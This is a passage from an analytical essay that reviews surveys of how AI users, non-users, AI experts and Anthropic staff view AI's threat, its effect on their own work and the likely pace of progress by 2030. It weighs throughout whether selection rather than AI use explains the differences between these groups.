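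It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that using AI makes people more relaxed about it. A country could become more relaxed because its economy is booming, even while each new user becomes a little more anxious. A poll that surveys a fresh sample every year can't separate the effect of the economy from the effect of using AI.

National trends also include people who are affected by AI without using it, such as an illustrator whose clients now generate their own pictures. A comparison of users with non-users would count her as having no experience of AI.

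## Surveys comparing people who use AI with people who do not

Most surveys about AI collect answers from each person only once, but researchers can still compare people who use AI with people who don't. Users are nearly always less worried about AI. In some surveys, people who rely on AI more also seem to expect it to do more of their own work. Selection could produce both patterns, because people sometimes decide whether to use AI based on the beliefs the survey measures.

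### How threatening AI seems

The largest gap in these surveys comes from Gallup, which asked whether AI is just one more technology or a new kind of threat. Daily users of generative AI were 36 points more likely than people who never use it to call AI just one more technology. The gap was 27 points for virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and about 20 points both for personalised content, such as film recommendations, and for smart devices, such as robotic vacuums and fitness trackers. The gap for generative AI is also smaller when all its users are included, not just daily ones. Since 41% of adults never used generative AI and 49% of all adults called AI just one more technology, about 59% of people who used it at all must have chosen that answer, 24 points more than among people who never used it.

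Owning a robotic vacuum teaches people almost nothing about whether AI threatens humanity, so the 20-point gap for smart devices suggests that people who like gadgets were more relaxed about AI to begin with. But device owners are probably also more likely to use ChatGPT, and some of the gap may come from that.

Some people who call AI just one more technology still expect a lot of it. In the same poll, 59% of adults thought AI would have more impact on society than the smartphone, and 49% called it just one more technology. These shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% of adults must believe both. Rosalind, who expects advanced AI within three years and looks forward to it, could be one of them. Gallup's question therefore separates people who feel threatened from people who don't, but it shows very little about how soon they expect advanced AI.

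Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues. About half of them expect AI to have a negative impact on society, compared with about four in ten or fewer in older groups. If using AI calmed people as much as the gap Gallup found between users and non-users suggests, young adults should be among the calmest. Young users may still be calmer than young non-users while young people as a whole worry more, perhaps because they have most of their working lives ahead of them. But age, or something associated with it, evidently outweighs any calming effect of use.

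Anthropic's Public Record, a survey YouGov ran for the company in late 2025, covered 51,993 people aged 16 and over. Respondents chose the harms that concerned them from a list of 20 and rated how worried they were. Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so its percentages include a lot of mild worry. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. For becoming dependent on AI and losing the ability to think for oneself, the figures were 46% and 62%.

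Education probably hides some of the difference in worry about job loss. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried than people who had gone no further than high school, and the heaviest users were more likely than others to have been to college. Among equally educated people, the gap between users and non-users might therefore be wider than 16 points. Employment could have the opposite effect, because everyone who uses AI at work has a job, while the non-users presumably include people who are looking for one.

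The answers about dependency show how a belief can affect use. About a fifth of the people who worried about becoming dependent said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. The simplest explanation is that people who fear relying on AI avoid relying on it. A researcher who saw only that heavy users worry less might conclude that experience had reassured them, when some of the worried people had avoided relying on AI in the first place.

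Only 27% of Americans worried about AI escaping human control, the least common fear in a survey charted in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. The rest may think this is unlikely or far off, or may never have given it much thought, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The most common fears were all about things that earlier technologies have already done, such as putting people out of work or spreading misinformation.

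About 6% of Americans used AI every day both for work and in their personal lives. They worried less than the general public about every harm listed in the survey, trusted every institution more, including AI companies, and were much less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop. But 74% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, about the same share as among all Americans (71%).

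Trust in a chatbot's answers is different from fear of what AI will do to the world. In *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 American chatbot users in December 2024 about trust, fairness and risk. They used a statistical method to group people by their pattern of answers and found three groups. The "Hesitant Skeptics" saw high risk and had little trust, the "Cautious Trusters" saw medium risk but trusted chatbots, and the "Confident Adopters" saw low risk and trusted them too. How often people used chatbots distinguished the groups better than any other factor. Frequent users were more likely to be Confident Adopters, and infrequent users were more likely to be Hesitant Skeptics.

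Tolsdorf and colleagues defined "risk" as the chance that a chatbot would produce a bad answer, such as one that was false, threatening or full of stereotypes. They deliberately left out large-scale harms, including effects on the economy, because a user can't observe those in a conversation. Their result is therefore more about perceived capability than perceived threat. It may also partly reflect skill, since daily users have probably learned which questions a chatbot answers badly and stopped asking them. The study had only 123 people in three groups, so the details could easily differ in another sample.

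### What people expect AI to do to their own work

Anthropic's (2026) survey of about 9,700 Claude users comes closer to measuring how near AI's effects seem. Anthropic matched people's answers to records of their Claude use from mid-May to early June 2026, so it did not have to rely on their memories. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person, left out anyone with fewer than five, and calculated what share of each person's sessions were "automated", meaning that the user handed over a task with little further input. Asking Claude to translate a document would count as automated, but spending an hour developing an argument with it would not.

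The survey asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, and what share it would be able to do in 12 months. They chose from five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all". Close to six in ten chose a higher band for next year than for today, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* overstates users' answers about what AI can do today. About 33% of users said AI could do 30% to 60% of their work, 14% said 60% to 90%, and around 4% chose the top band. Only the last two groups, about 18% of users, clearly thought AI could do more than half their work. The headline is right only if nearly everyone in the 30% to 60% band thought AI could do at least half.

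People's occupation and work experience affected how capable they thought AI was, but not how fast they expected it to improve. People in occupations that use Claude for many of their tasks gave higher estimates of what AI could do both today and next year, but they expected about the same increase as people in other occupations. People with at least 15 years of work experience thought AI could do a smaller share of their work than people in their first year did, by about ten percentage points, but the two groups expected similar progress.

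This seems to count against the idea that people who see more AI progress expect more of it. However, all of these people used Claude regularly, so most had probably seen it improve, and comparing them with each other would not show how they differ from people who had seen no progress. The bands are also wide, and anyone who already chose "nearly all" could not choose a higher one.

The users who delegated more and expected AI to take on a larger share of their work also thought it could do more of that work today. They were more optimistic about their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, sense of meaning, autonomy and contact with other people at work. The differences were largest for pay and finding a job.

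One in ten respondents thought they were likely or very likely to lose their job within a year, and 38% of that group, or about 4% of all respondents, cited AI when explaining why. Respondents were more worried for others, and over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60%. Some of this gap may come from the usual tendency to think that misfortune happens to other people, although junior staff may really be at greater risk.

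An earlier Anthropic study, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), analysed open-ended interviews with 80,508 people who had personal Claude accounts. About a fifth raised the danger of AI displacing workers. Claude read the transcripts, inferred people's occupations and judged whether they thought their own role was at risk. The study measured an occupation's exposure by the share of its tasks for which people use Claude. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned a threat to their own job three times as often as people in the least exposed quarter. For each additional ten points of exposure, the share mentioning such a threat was 1.3 percentage points higher.

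People were also more likely to think their job was in danger the more AI had sped up their work. This makes sense if someone who now finishes in 15 minutes what used to take two hours wonders what her employer will do with the time saved. But people whom AI had slowed down were worried too. Some of them were artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help them but feared that it would take their commissions anyway.

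The people who gained the most speed were more fearful, while the people who delegated the most were more hopeful. These findings could both be right if many heavy delegators use AI to do new kinds of work rather than to do the same work faster. In the interviews, people who mentioned productivity talked more often about doing new kinds of work (48%) than about doing the same work faster (40%). A shop owner who has Claude build a website has gained an ability, while a bookkeeper who now reconciles accounts in a tenth of the time may have lost most of her job.

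The two studies also measured different things. In the interviews, a person counted as worried only if the subject came up, and Claude may have misread some of what people said. The later survey asked everyone directly but reported how many expected good effects, and someone can expect better pay and still fear losing their job. Neither study provides much evidence about people who don't use Claude. Three in ten of the later survey's respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

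### From "workers" to "me"

People may expect AI to transform work in general without expecting it to affect their own. In Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), 62% of American adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected one on themselves. Ford used the same data to test whether heavy AI users distinguish less between the two than other people do. He limited his analysis to about 5,100 employed people who had given a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 71% expected a major impact on workers generally and 40% expected one on themselves.

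Ford's main measure is the "translation rate" from societal to personal concern. It is the share of people who expect a major impact on themselves among those who expect one on workers generally, minus the same share among those who do not. A rate of 1 would mean everyone who expected a major impact on workers also expected one on themselves, and nobody else did. A rate of 0 would mean the two answers were unrelated. Ford's model predicts these shares for light and heavy users.

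| Expects a major impact on workers generally | Light users who expect one on themselves | Heavy users who expect one on themselves |
|---|---|---|
| No | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| Yes | 48.7% | 59.1% |
| Translation rate (the difference, as a fraction) | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Among people who expected AI to have a major impact on workers, about 49% of light users and 59% of heavy users expected to feel it themselves. Ford's introduction gives rates of 41% and 51%, slightly higher than those in his tables. Elsewhere he gives 49% and 59%, but those are the shares in the second row of the table.

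Heavy and light users differ in many ways, so Ford reweighted light users' answers until the two groups matched in age, income, education, sex, race, industry and region. The difference between their translation rates barely changed, from 0.12 with Pew's ordinary survey weights to 0.10 with Ford's. It was still 0.10 when he let each of the other traits have its own effect on the translation rate. Ford takes the higher rate among heavy users as evidence against the idea that people find comfort in AI's limits.

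However, the data are weak evidence about today's tools. Pew ran the survey from 12 to 18 December 2022, when ChatGPT was less than three weeks old. It described AI as designed to learn tasks that humans do, such as "recognizing speech or pictures", and asked people for "just your impression" of how often they interacted with it (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023, *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*). Ford's heavy users were those who answered "several times a day" or "almost constantly". Hardly any of that use can have involved a chatbot like ChatGPT.

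The answers also depended on whether people knew which services use AI. Only 51% of adults knew that email services use it to catch spam, and 57% knew that music services use it to recommend songs, so two people with the same phones and habits could answer very differently. Kennedy and colleagues found that 44% of people who identified all six everyday uses of AI in a quiz said they interacted with it at least several times a day, compared with 12% of those who got two or fewer right. Ford's "heavy use" therefore partly measures knowledge of where AI is used, and people with that knowledge might well find it easier to imagine AI in their own job.

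The main problem in interpreting the result is that Pew asked about impact, not harm. Ford writes of "concern" and "risk", but a radiographer who expected AI to double her productivity and pay would have answered "major impact" just as readily as one who expected to lose her job. The translation rate is therefore a better measure of how near to their own lives people expect AI's effects to come than of how threatened they feel. Read that way, Ford's result agrees with the answers of Claude users who delegated more and expected AI to do more of their work.

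Ford's other piece of evidence that heavy use itself made the difference is weak. Among people who expected no major impact on workers generally, heavy users were no more likely than others to expect a personal impact, as he would predict if no hidden trait were distorting the results. But people who think AI won't do much to workers have little reason to think it will do much to them, whatever their other traits, and fewer than one in ten did. The test would therefore probably have missed a hidden trait even if there was one.

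Ford accepts that heavy users may work in jobs that really are more exposed, and that people who already connected AI with their work may have used it more for that reason. He calls the result a correlation between people's views and their AI use, not a measured effect of using AI.

### Seeing magic or a mind in AI

Using AI often and knowing how it works seem to affect beliefs differently. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found across several studies that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. The reason was that they were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, not that they thought it was more capable or less dangerous. On this evidence, learning how AI works makes it seem more ordinary and less appealing, so some users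 may be enthusiastic because they understand it poorly.

Frequent use may, by contrast, make AI seem more likely to have a mind. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, surveyed 300 US residents. About two-thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had some form of conscious experience, and people who used it more often were more likely to think so. Like the other surveys, this one can't show whether talking to ChatGPT gave people that impression or whether people who sense a mind in it enjoy talking to it more. The Singapore experiment, in which five evenings of conversation made ChatGPT seem a little more alive, is weak evidence that conversation has some effect.

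The relationship between knowledge and worry also varies between studies. In Pew's 2022 survey, 31% of the people who identified all six everyday uses of AI were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 42% of those who got two or fewer right. But *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. The kind of knowledge may explain the difference. Learning that a spam filter uses AI makes AI sound harmless, but learning how a company collected a chatbot's training text may not.

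Li and colleagues also tested which of AI's faults people notice. They gave 960 Americans short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, which might, for example, give a wrong answer to a trivia question. People were widely aware of faults that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that arise earlier, in how companies design, train and release AI. A daily user can therefore become good at judging a chatbot's mistakes while learning nothing about the decisions behind it, and she may be calm about dangers that using it could not have shown her.

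### How far selection could explain the results

Selection alone could produce all of these patterns between use and belief. For each one, the table gives an explanation in which AI use changed no one's mind, and shows what the researchers did about the problem.

| Finding | How selection could produce it | What the researchers did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users of generative AI are more likely to call AI just one more technology (Gallup) | People who are relaxed about technology take up AI sooner | Published unadjusted figures, though the gaps for other technologies are a rough check |
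| Daily users at work worry less about job loss and dependency (Anthropic) | Early adopters worry less about everything, and people who fear AI avoid it | Reported that early adopters are common among the heaviest users |
| Frequent chatbot users trust chatbots more (Tolsdorf and colleagues) | People who distrust chatbots use them less or give up | Examined demographic traits as well as use |
| Heavy delegators expect AI to do more of their work and are more hopeful (Anthropic) | Optimists hand over more tasks | Used records of use and allowed for how long people had been using Claude |
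| People in exposed jobs mention a threat to their job more often (Anthropic) | People who feel threatened may try Claude, or answer a survey about AI, for that reason | Measured exposure from records of Claude use, not from people's opinions |
| Heavy users are more likely to expect AI to affect them personally (Ford) | People who already connect AI with their work use it more, or notice it more | Matched heavy and light users on age, income, industry and other traits |

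The Public Record gives enough detail to show that selection alone could explain why people who use AI daily at work worry less about job loss than non-users. Nearly two-thirds of the people who used AI daily for both work and personal life described themselves as early to try new technology, compared with 30% of the general public. If using AI has no effect on worry, two-thirds of daily users at work and 10% of non-users are early adopters, and 45% of early adopters and 73% of other people worry about job loss, then 54% of daily users, 70% of non-users and 65% of the public will be worried. The survey's actual figures were 54%, 70% and 64%.

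The 10%, 45% and 73% are invented to fit, so the example doesn't prove that selection explains the whole gap. A 28-point difference in worry between early adopters and everyone else would be large but not absurd, and Anthropic itself thinks the outlook of early adopters probably explains why the heaviest users worry less.

Many people who don't use chatbots avoid them by choice. The major reasons they most often gave Gottfried and colleagues were lack of interest, followed by concerns about data privacy and accuracy, which are opinions about AI they formed without regular use. About seven in ten said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who said they were not at all likely to.

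Ford matched people on income and industry, but probably most needed to rule out a liking for new technology. The same Pew survey measured this, and Kennedy and colleagues report some results by how well enjoying new technology describes people, but Ford left the measure out. The survey of 9,700 Claude users came closer to dealing with the problem. Early adopters tend to be keener on AI, so Anthropic used how long each person had been using Claude as a rough stand-in for enthusiasm, and the link between delegating and optimism hardly changed. Selection is therefore a less likely explanation for this result than for the others, although new users can be enthusiasts too.

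Studies that don't rely on a single survey give stronger evidence on selection. Before ChatGPT existed, the Danes who later tried it favoured AI in health care more than other people did. In the UK experiment, using ChatGPT made people less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity. Neither study used Gallup's question, but together they suggest that using AI makes people somewhat calmer about it, and that much of the gap between users and non-users existed before the users started.

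### Whether "nearer" and "more benign" go together

Of these surveys, only the one of 9,700 Claude users measured both beliefs directly in the same people. Among the heaviest delegators, the two beliefs went together. The heavy users Ford surveyed thought AI's effects would come closer to their own lives, but he did not measure whether they welcomed this. Gallup and the Public Record show that users feel less threatened, but neither shows whether users expect advanced AI sooner.

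The interviews with 80,508 Claude users are the main evidence against a general rule. People in the most exposed jobs, where Claude already does many of the tasks, presumably see AI's effects as close, and they were more afraid for their jobs. Whether people welcome AI's nearness may therefore depend less on how much they use it than on how it affects the value of their work. Early-career workers fit this explanation. They were much more worried about losing their jobs than senior people were, and among those who said who gained from AI's help, only 60% said they did themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals.

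None of these surveys asked when people expect advanced AI, although Sacher and colleagues did ask regular AI users about 2030. Even the clearest result concerns people's own tasks over the next 12 months. An accountant could expect AI to do most of her routine work within a year and still think that AI that can make major discoveries on its own is 40 years away.

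## The same questions put to US adults and to Anthropic's staff

In August 2026, Anthropic asked the American public and its own staff mostly the same questions about the future of AI, including what AI will be able to do by 2030. Sacher and colleagues published the comparison that October. These questions are much closer to asking how near advanced AI seems than the ones in the earlier surveys. Gallup had asked people how threatening AI seemed, and the Pew question that Ford analysed was about how much AI would affect them.

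Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed the public online from 11 to 23 August, drawing a separate sample on each of eight days. Some people answered more than once, and removing the repeats cut the number of completed questionnaires from 16,395 to 10,980, according to Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. The researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population on age, sex, race, education, region and household income. Anthropic polled its staff from 9 to 12 August. The 1,334 who answered came from every department, and the researchers did not weight the staff's answers.

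Everyone saw eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and said when they thought AI could do each one as well as a skilled professional. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not any company would use AI that way. Someone who expects AI to manage seven or eight of these tasks by 2030 comes close to expecting advanced AI by then. People also answered questions about their own jobs, including how many of their working hours AI could cover and how much time it saves them.

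The table shows the main results, including some that TecnoAndroid reports from the study.

| Belief | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a study | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do this by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will never be able to do a particular task | 19% to 40%, depending on the task | 2% at most |
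| Average share of own working hours AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers only) | 75% |
| AI could do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | 5% (workers only) | Over half |
| With AI, a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% (users at work) | 59% |

### Where the two groups part

About three-quarters of US adults, and a similar share of Anthropic's staff, thought that AI couldn't yet design, run and publish a study. Among those who thought this, roughly one in six US adults expected AI to be able to do so by 2027, compared with seven in eight staff.

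Many adults also think AI will never be able to do some tasks. The highest "never" figure, 40%, was probably for the Nobel-level discovery, since that is the hardest task. If so, about as many adults think AI will never make such a discovery as think it will do so by 2030, and only about a fifth expect it later than that. An average date would then match few people's opinions. People who say "never" may also be difficult to persuade with a better chatbot, because some of them will think machines can't do the task even in principle.

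The gap between 91% and 39% probably exaggerates how differently the two groups think. These are shares of people, and someone who thinks a discovery by 2030 is 55% likely may give the same answer as someone who is certain of it. Suppose that people say "by 2030" whenever they put the chance above 50%, and that opinions within each group vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average member of the public would then put the chance at about 46% and the average employee at about 70%, a difference of 24 points rather than 52. The difference would be larger if opinions within each group varied more widely.

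The question about people's own work avoids this problem because respondents gave a percentage, and the gap is still 47 points. Staff also estimated how much of the work AI does in building a frontier model. Their median answers were 51% today, 80% by the end of 2027 and 95% by 2030, a little over four years away.

Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change in any answer. Chance would rarely produce a five-point rise in samples this big, so some Americans probably came to see such a discovery as nearer. Few people's AI use can have changed much in five weeks, so news about AI is a more plausible cause than experience of it.

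### From expectations to economic growth

Sacher and colleagues also calculated what each person's answers would mean for the economy, so nobody had to forecast growth directly. They put five answers from each person into an economic model built by Anthropic. These answers covered what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much it will do by itself, how much time it will save and how long displaced workers will need to find new jobs.

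The median American's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median Anthropic employee's implied 17.1%. The economy grew by 2.2% last year, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, which relays a Business Insider report. An economy doubles in about 13 years at 5.4% annual growth and in under four and a half years at 17.1%.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the model to the public, describes an "extreme" scenario in which growth reaches 15% a year. Some of the economists who reviewed the model thought this scenario was better treated as a thought experiment. The typical employee's answers go beyond the extreme scenario, and about one in ten of the American respondents gave answers in line with it.

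The growth figures leave out people who had no view on some questions. Half of the public sample answered about 2027 and half about 2030, and only about 59% of the 2030 half answered every question the model needed, compared with 82% of staff. The model, which Anthropic calls a stark simplification, also leaves out factors such as government policy, recessions and possible catastrophes, so it could produce a high growth forecast for someone who expects AI to cause a disaster in 2029.

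Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the growth gap, according to the study's appendix. For tasks that suit AI, such as summarising a document, 85% of staff said it cut the time by at least half. But the experienced programmers in METR's early 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's staff have much better tools than those programmers had and may be right, but their estimates are still impressions.

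### Non-users, regular users and staff

In the study, 28% of American adults who had never used AI expected it to manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 56% of those who used it regularly at work and 96% of Anthropic's staff. Regular users were 28 percentage points above people who had never used AI and 40 points below the staff.

The difference between non-users and regular users is 28 of the 68 points, or about 41% of the gap between non-users and staff. This doesn't mean that use explains 41% of the gap, partly because the fraction depends on how we measure the gap. The odds, which matter when shares come close to 100%, rise by a factor of 3.3 from non-users to regular users (0.39 to 1.27) and by a factor of 19 from regular users to staff (1.27 to 24). On a logarithmic scale, where we can add the two steps, the first accounts for only about 29% of the total.

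The more serious problem is that selection affects both steps, so neither measures the effect of using AI. Regular users have different jobs from non-users. A paralegal with an AI subscription from her firm has work that AI can plausibly do, whereas a roofer may never have used AI because it can't help him with roofing. The comparison also leaves out people in between, such as those who tried a chatbot and gave up on it.

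The 40-point gap between regular users and staff is also a poor estimate of the effect of everything other than use. "Regular use" at work could mean asking a chatbot three questions a day, whereas Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's AI agents work several times as many hours as its staff. Some of the 40 points could therefore come from staff using AI much more than almost any other workers do. But staff also chose to join an AI developer, and their colleagues and their stake in the company may affect their views. The comparison is consistent with use causing most of the 68 points or almost none of them.

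Comparing people in similar occupations removes only some of the difference. On average, American workers thought AI could cover 28% of their working hours by 2030. The figure was 33% in computing, engineering and science, and 40% among regular AI users in those fields. Anthropic's staff gave 75%. Limiting the comparison to technical workers who regularly use AI therefore closes 12 of the 47 points, about a quarter of the gap. The match is still imperfect because Anthropic's figure includes its lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, though their inclusion probably makes the gap smaller.

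A third group shows that people don't have to work at Anthropic to have high expectations. In September, Anthropic put a short version of the questions on its website, and 23,075 visitors from 146 countries answered within 48 hours. Their answers implied US growth of 12.5%, more than halfway from the public's 5.4% to the staff's 17.1%. Most of these visitors presumably had no access to unreleased models, but they were all interested enough in AI and the economy to fill in a quiz about it on an AI company's website. The result shows how far selection alone can move the typical answer, though it doesn't prove that interest comes before use, since many of the visitors may work with AI and some may be insiders elsewhere.

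Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of the study's researchers, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. If so, what happens inside it may be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere. If staff expect so much because of their experience with AI, heavy users in other companies should give similar answers by early 2028. But if the staff's expectations come mainly from the sort of people who join an AI developer, a wide gap should remain however much everyone else uses AI. Researchers could also question recruits before their first day and again a year later to see how much of the difference existed before they joined.

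### Whether better models explain the gap

IT之家 suggests the gap may exist because staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before their release, while more of the American workforce does manual or service work. Workers in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the smallest share of their jobs by 2030.

About a quarter of US adults and a similar share of Anthropic's staff thought AI could already run and publish a study. If staff expected more of future AI simply because they had access to better models than the public had seen, they should also have rated present AI more highly, so the similar answers count against that explanation. TecnoAndroid makes this argument and concludes that the two groups differ mainly in how they expect AI progress to unfold.

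But staff may have answered with only publicly available models in mind. An employee who had watched an unreleased model do something remarkable might leave it out of her answer about today's AI, then count it when judging what AI will do by 2027. Her access to unreleased models would then raise the pace of progress she expects without changing her estimate of what AI can do today.

The two groups may also agree about what AI can do today for different reasons. Some members of the public may think a chatbot can already publish a study because it writes fluently about research, while staff who agree may have spent months giving agents research tasks. Other members of the public may have tried only a free chatbot and underestimate the best AI. If the public's overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel out, its average could match that of well-informed staff by chance. The researchers could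 test this by asking people why they chose their answers, or by having them predict whether a particular model will pass a particular test.

The access explanation fits the results better if it means that staff have seen more of the trend than most people, like Wanda, the invented programmer who gave an earlier date than Tom. That could explain why staff expect a faster pace, but it doesn't show whether they are right to expect the pace to continue.

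The two groups also seem to reason alike about AI's effect on unemployment. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. A typical Anthropic employee and an accountant in Ohio who both think AI will be able to do half of their work should therefore have fairly similar expectations about unemployment. Sacher and colleagues infer that the groups share a theory of the labour market but have had different experiences of what AI can do. The shared theory is a reasonable reading of the answers, but the answers don't establish the role of experience, because people who had formed different expectations without any experience could show the same relationship.

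### How far the company's own survey can be trusted

Anthropic sells Claude, and the value of AI companies depends partly on how capable people expect AI to become, so it has an interest in a finding that those who know AI best expect dramatic progress. The finding could also embarrass the company, since it shows staff forecasting high unemployment, and Anthropic stressed that their answers were not its plans or official forecasts. Deliberate distortion seems less likely than a subtler problem: people may give their employer the answers they think a good employee would give. TecnoAndroid suggests treating the 91% as a measure of conviction inside the company, not of the forecast's accuracy.

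Staff who were excited about AI may also have been more likely to take the poll. This could have made the staff look more unanimous than they are, but it is very unlikely to have created the difference from the public. Among staff who replied, 91% expected a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 39% of the public. If only a third of the staff answered, the true share among all staff would be as low as 39% only if 13% of the others expected such a discovery. If half answered, the respondents who expected one would by themselves make up more than 45% of the company, so the staff's share would be higher than the public's whatever the others thought.

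The public survey recruited people who had signed up to an online panel, so it missed adults who don't use the internet and perhaps underrepresented people who dislike technology. Weighting by age or income can't fully correct that. Respondents could also answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left these people out of each result. If we count them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the public's share falls from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but couldn't answer "don't know". The use of an online panel and the exclusion of "don't know" answers probably both made the public look closer to the staff than it is.

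Differences in pay and education are harder to adjust for, because the researchers weighted the public to resemble Americans in general, not Anthropic's employees. Comparing technical workers helps, but a software engineer at an insurance company may earn much less than one at Anthropic. Pay might affect how much people fear advanced AI more than when they expect it to arrive. Two colleagues could both expect their jobs to disappear by 2030, yet the one with large savings might be fairly calm about it and the one with none terrified.

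### What AI experts expect and hope

If working closely with AI were enough to make people expect advanced AI soon, experts outside the companies should mostly share the staff's expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from specialists and from people with strong forecasting records. In results it published in June 2026, the median expert on its panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

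That date assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), so AGI would become more likely than not only later. The institute's best forecasters, whom it calls superforecasters, gave a median of 2047, so the experts were not unusually cautious.

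The institute's definition is much more demanding than the tasks in Anthropic's survey. An AI system might make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry in 2030 and still be worse than a good divorce lawyer at settling a custody dispute, so a person could agree with the staff about the discovery and with the experts about AGI. But the difference in definition would have to explain a gap of about 20 years, which seems like a lot given that over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030. The experts may also be wrong, and the institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

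Expertise in AI does not reliably lead people to expect advanced AI soon. Two in five American adults told Morning Consult that AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and probably few of them have studied machine learning. Some of them may well expect advanced AI earlier than people who have published papers on it.

AI experts tend to be more hopeful about AI than the public. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It drew the experts from lists of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Over the next 20 years, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States, compared with 17% of the public. About three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.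 Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, describes a separate survey in which technical experts were also more optimistic than other people.

The experts shared some of the public's concerns. Seventy per cent of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and more than half of each group worried that the government would do too little to regulate it. Experts were also more likely than the public to expect job losses where they probably knew more about the technology. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs over 20 years, against 33% of the public.

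The experts also disagreed with one another. Among them, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. The figures for the general public were 22% and 12%, so experts of both sexes were more hopeful, but the gap between men and women was wider among experts. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Working at a company may make people trust AI firms more, or people who already trust those firms may be more likely to work at one.

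These results are two years old and cover only the experts who replied. Conference authors are also not necessarily heavy users of AI products, and they seem to have a poor sense of how much other people use AI. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that nearly 80% of the experts thought Americans interacted with AI several times a day or more. Only 27% of Americans said they did. Some of the difference may be because people don't notice the AI in their email or music apps, but experts may also be generalising from their own lives. If Anthropic's staff do the same, they could be overestimating how quickly other workplaces will adopt AI, which might inflate their forecasts of growth and unemployment. It would not explain their answers about the eight tasks, which were about what AI could do, not whether anyone would use it.

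### Expecting it soon and fearing it

On jobs, Pew's experts and Anthropic's staff differ from the public in opposite directions. Only 25% of the experts were highly concerned that AI would lead to job losses, compared with 56% of the public. Most of Anthropic's staff expect US unemployment, now 4.2%, to be above 12% in 2030, while most American workers expect it to be about 8% or less. Pew's experts answered two years earlier, and they were asked about a longer period and about their concern rather than for a forecast. Still, their optimism does not show that the people closest to AI expect it to do little harm.

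The staff's forecast of unemployment also doesn't mean they are afraid. When Anthropic asked them about their own company, 95% expected it to have more employees within a year, according to NDTV. They seem to expect the disruption to fall mostly on other people, at least at first, as did many of the Claude users Anthropic surveyed. Users who expected a lot from AI also tended to be optimistic about their own work.

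The same employee can forecast both 12% unemployment and an economy that doubles in less than five years. Piotr, the history teacher who dreads advanced AI, would probably focus on the unemployment, and Rosalind on what the growth might pay for. Even if they both accepted the same precise forecast, they could still disagree about whether to be afraid.

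## What insiders see, say and do

Anthropic's survey showed how soon its staff expect advanced AI, and that most of them expect high unemployment to come with it. It revealed little about whether they fear something worse, such as people losing control of the technology. Evidence on that comes mainly from what insiders have said in public and what they lost by saying it. People who speak out are not a random sample of their colleagues, so their statements are better evidence that a belief exists inside these companies than of how many people hold it.

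### Warnings from inside the companies

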